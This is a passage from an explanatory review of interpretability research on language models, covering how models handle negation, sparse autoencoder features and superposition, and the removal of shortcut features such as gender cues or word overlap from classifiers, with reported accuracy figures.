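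Newer models still ignore "not" fairly often. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model repeated the answer it had correctly given to the ordinary question. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally. Because the questions are odd, a model might take the "not" for a mistake, in which case these figures would overstate how often models misunderstand negation.

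Yoon and colleagues found that, inside four open models, negation mainly weakens the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris" for a capital city. They emphasise the weakening more than Zhou and colleagues do, although both studies found both effects. The studies used different models and forms of question, so each account could be right for its own setting.

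### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

In Gemma 3-12B, one of these four models, Yoon and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they helped an alternative answer win under negation. The top 1%, or 3,533 neurons, accounted for about 40% of the total positive effect, so even a perfect formula for any one of them would explain very little about how the model handles "not".

Another difficulty is that one neuron can serve several unrelated features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a language model represents more features than it has separate directions in its activations, so features share neurons. A formula can join several features with OR, as it does for polysemantic image units, but it can't separate their effects.

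A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the sharing. It is a small network trained on the activations of one layer, in two steps:

features = σ(activations × encoder weights + constant)

reconstructed activations = features × decoder weights + constant

There are many more features than activations. The function σ and the training keep nearly all features at zero for any one input, so each input must be rebuilt from the few that are active. Zhou and colleagues note that a layer with over 10,000 neurons can be represented by fewer than 100 active features. Ideally, each active feature stands for one thing.

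The low firing rates would also make a high IoU score in the formula search harder to get by accident. An always-true formula scores 0.01 for a feature that is on for 1% of pairs, compared with nearly 0.6 for unit 473.

The usual way to find out what a feature stands for is to show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a description. Liu and Deng object that this method is correlational because it describes when the feature is active but not what it does. The same objection applies to a neuron's logical formula.

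Their own method uses the model's weights to predict which word a feature promotes, then sets the feature to zero and checks whether that word's score changes. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the feature changed the score more than zeroing a comparison feature of equal strength in 88–100% of pairs. By their criteria, though, only about a quarter of Gemma-2's features promote a coherent group of words.

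SAEs can also split activations up wrongly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trains them on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features blended those that tended to occur together, while one with exactly 11 recovered every feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds similar blending when an SAE has too few features in total. Such blending is a particular worry for shortcuts, because a cue word and the property it stands in for occur together by definition.

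Evidence from real models can also be limited. Zhou and colleagues inspected roughly 50 SAE features for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable features that promoted the negated idea, across 8 of the prompts.

### Removing shortcut features and measuring accuracy

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that shows which texts activate an SAE feature and which labels the classifier confuses on those texts. Mu and Andreas similarly measured accuracy while a neuron was on. In both cases, the feature or neuron may be on during the mistakes without causing them.

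A method called SHIFT, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks and colleagues, goes further by deleting features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) both use an automated version, in which a classifier has to predict a person's profession from a text. Suppose that in the training data all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier can then succeed by recognising gender. The test runs as follows:

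1. Train the classifier on the biased data.
2. Find the SAE features that best predict gender, and set them to zero.
3. Measure accuracy on profession in a balanced set, where gender is no help.
4. Compare the gain with that of a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and balanced training would give 90%, the score is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

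An IoU score can't show whether a model relies on a neuron. Here the researchers test this by changing the features and checking whether the classifier's answers improve where the shortcut fails. However, the automated version needs someone to name the shortcut in advance and supply labels for it. A formula search can find a cue that nobody singled out, provided the cue is on the list of concepts.

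Gender is also an easy case because it is irrelevant to the correct answer. Word overlap and negation do matter for inference, and Joshi and colleagues found that removing such necessary features from a model's representations significantly hurt performance.

*UNMASK* includes a comparable NLI test that doesn't use an SAE. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE, a method that erases chosen information from a model's activations by removing the directions that carry it. When they erased the confirmed shortcuts from BERT, its accuracy fell by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. They judge LEACE ineffective for BERT. RoBERTa lost only about two points on SNLI.

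Changing the training worked better. A small model was trained on the shortcut patterns alone, and its answers were combined with BERT's during training so that BERT benefited less from learning the same patterns. Pairs from rare combinations of pattern and label also got more weight. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS and fell by at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS started at 74.5% and rose by about four points.
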